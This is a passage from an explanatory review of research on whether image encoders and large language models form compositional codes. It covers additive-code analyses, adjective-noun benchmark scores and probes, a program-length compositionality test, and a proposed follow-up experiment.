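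Real image encoders only partly meet the conditions. Uselis and colleagues tested several families of encoders, including CLIP, which learns from images and captions. An additive model explained about 40% to 60% of the relevant variance in their codes, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. On all three datasets, classifiers trained on more additive codes were also more accurate on combinations left out of the classifiers' training. The encoders' training data may have included such combinations, so this is evidence about how well a new classifier can use a code rather than how well an encoder handles combinations that are new to it.

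### Language models

A language model's codes can contain information about a combination even when the model answers questions about it poorly. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested 12 open-weight models on three tasks. The first was to decide whether a sentence still follows when an adjective is removed. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "the alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply that a thief was arrested. The second was to decide whether an adjective still applies when the noun is replaced with a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. The third was to recognize that "trenchcoat" is closer in meaning to "coat" than "turncoat" is.

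The scores varied widely, and neither larger models nor models trained to follow instructions did consistently better. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for removing an adjective:

| Family | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 77.97 | 18.01 | 78.49 |
| CodeLlama | 78.49 | 75.36 | 54.92 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.58 | 20.87 | 12.62 |
| Gemma 2 | 78.49 | 29.61 | 59.76 |

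Three models scored exactly 78.49. A model that gave the same answer to every question would get this score if that answer were right about 85% of the time. On the category task, five models scored exactly 33.33, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer when half the correct answers are yes. Some of the variation in scores may therefore reflect a preference for one answer rather than any ability to combine meanings.

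For the first two tasks, linear probes recovered the correct answer from the models' hidden states better than a random baseline, often most clearly in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably develop compositional codes but don't consistently turn them into correct answers. However, the probes show only that the answer is partly decodable. They don't show that the code for "new record" is built from codes for "new" and "record", or that the models use this information.

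Testing how large language models handle new combinations is harder still, because their training text may already contain the combinations in the test. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, avoided this problem by showing a model every example and asking it to write a program that reproduces them. Each example paired four letters with a grid of 16 cells. Each letter controlled four of the cells and had two possible values, so there were 16 examples in all.

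A program can list all the examples or give a short rule for each letter. By the researchers' measure, a complete list has a length of 320 and the rules have a length of 40. They converted the lengths to a score from 0 to 100, with a penalty for mistakes:

| Model | Each letter controls a row | Each letter controls random cells |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.69 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.92 | 10.00 |
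| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.80 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The random arrangement is just as compositional as the rows, but its structure is harder to spot. With random cells, o3-mini's programs averaged 318 in length and made almost no mistakes, so it was nearly always writing out a lookup table. All 11 models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The test also contains no new combinations and doesn't examine the models' latent codes.

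New lookup tables could provide both. If a model learned several invented tables from a prompt, one at a time, and then had to apply two in sequence, the answer could not have appeared in its training text. The analyst could then compare the model's code for each new pair with the code predicted from its parts, and check whether the model gave wrong answers for the pairs where the two codes differed most.
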